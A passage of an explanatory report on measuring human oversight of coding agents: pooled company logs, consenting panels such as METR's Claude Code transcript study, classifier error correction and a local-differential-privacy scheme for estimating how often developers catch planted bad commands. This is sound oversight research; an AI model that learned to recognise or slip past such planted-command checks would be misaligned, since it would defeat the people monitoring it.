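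A customer that logs commands can find out what Anthropic can't, such as whether a deleted folder held the only copy of some records. It can also ask the developer why they approved the deletion. But one company may see too few serious mistakes to measure a catch rate. Several companies could agree on definitions, fill in the four cells from their own logs and share only the totals.

A consenting panel lets researchers check a model's reading of transcripts against human judgment. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts supplied by seven of METR's technical staff. A model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR compared them with. METR also noticed that the model tended to assume success when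 a user quit without complaining. In a study of trust, the same error would count people who had given up on the agent as satisfied users.

Seven people at one organisation can't represent Claude Code's users, and 34 estimates are a weak check. In Anthropic's pilot, METR studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, roughly 47 times as many as the seven people's, but couldn't read any of them. A company could combine the two approaches by measuring a classifier's errors on a panel whose conversations can be read, then using those errors to correct the figures from a larger sample that can't be. The correction would be reliable only if the classifier made similar errors on both groups. Public collections such as *SWE-chat*, whose contributors opt in, could help with this.

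Panels can also connect what people do with what they think. Anthropic tells participants in its Anthropic Interviewer studies that it may combine their answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their Claude usage and compare their answers across studies. Anthropic could use the combined data to examine whether people who say they trust the agent also check it less. It would need consent to look at individual decisions before it could learn whether people check the agent at the right moments.

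A product can keep the raw records on the user's device by doing the counting there. A coding agent often runs on the developer's own computer, so the product could count how often that person refused planted commands and ordinary ones, then send only the totals. It could also add noise to the totals before sending them, an approach called local differential privacy, which Liu and colleagues mention as future work.

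In a simple version, each device reports whether its user refused a planted command. Half the time it sends the true answer, and otherwise it sends a random yes or no. No single report reveals much, but the company can still estimate the catch rate:

Estimated catch rate = 2 × (share of "yes" reports − 25%)

If 32% of devices report yes, the estimate is 14%. With 10,000 users, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 without the added noise. With 200 users, the margin is about 13 points, so the estimate would be of little use for a group that small.

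The method works less well for ordinary approvals, where the device would need its own classifier to judge whether each approval was right. If that classifier made mistakes, the company couldn't go back and read the cases, because it would have only the totals.
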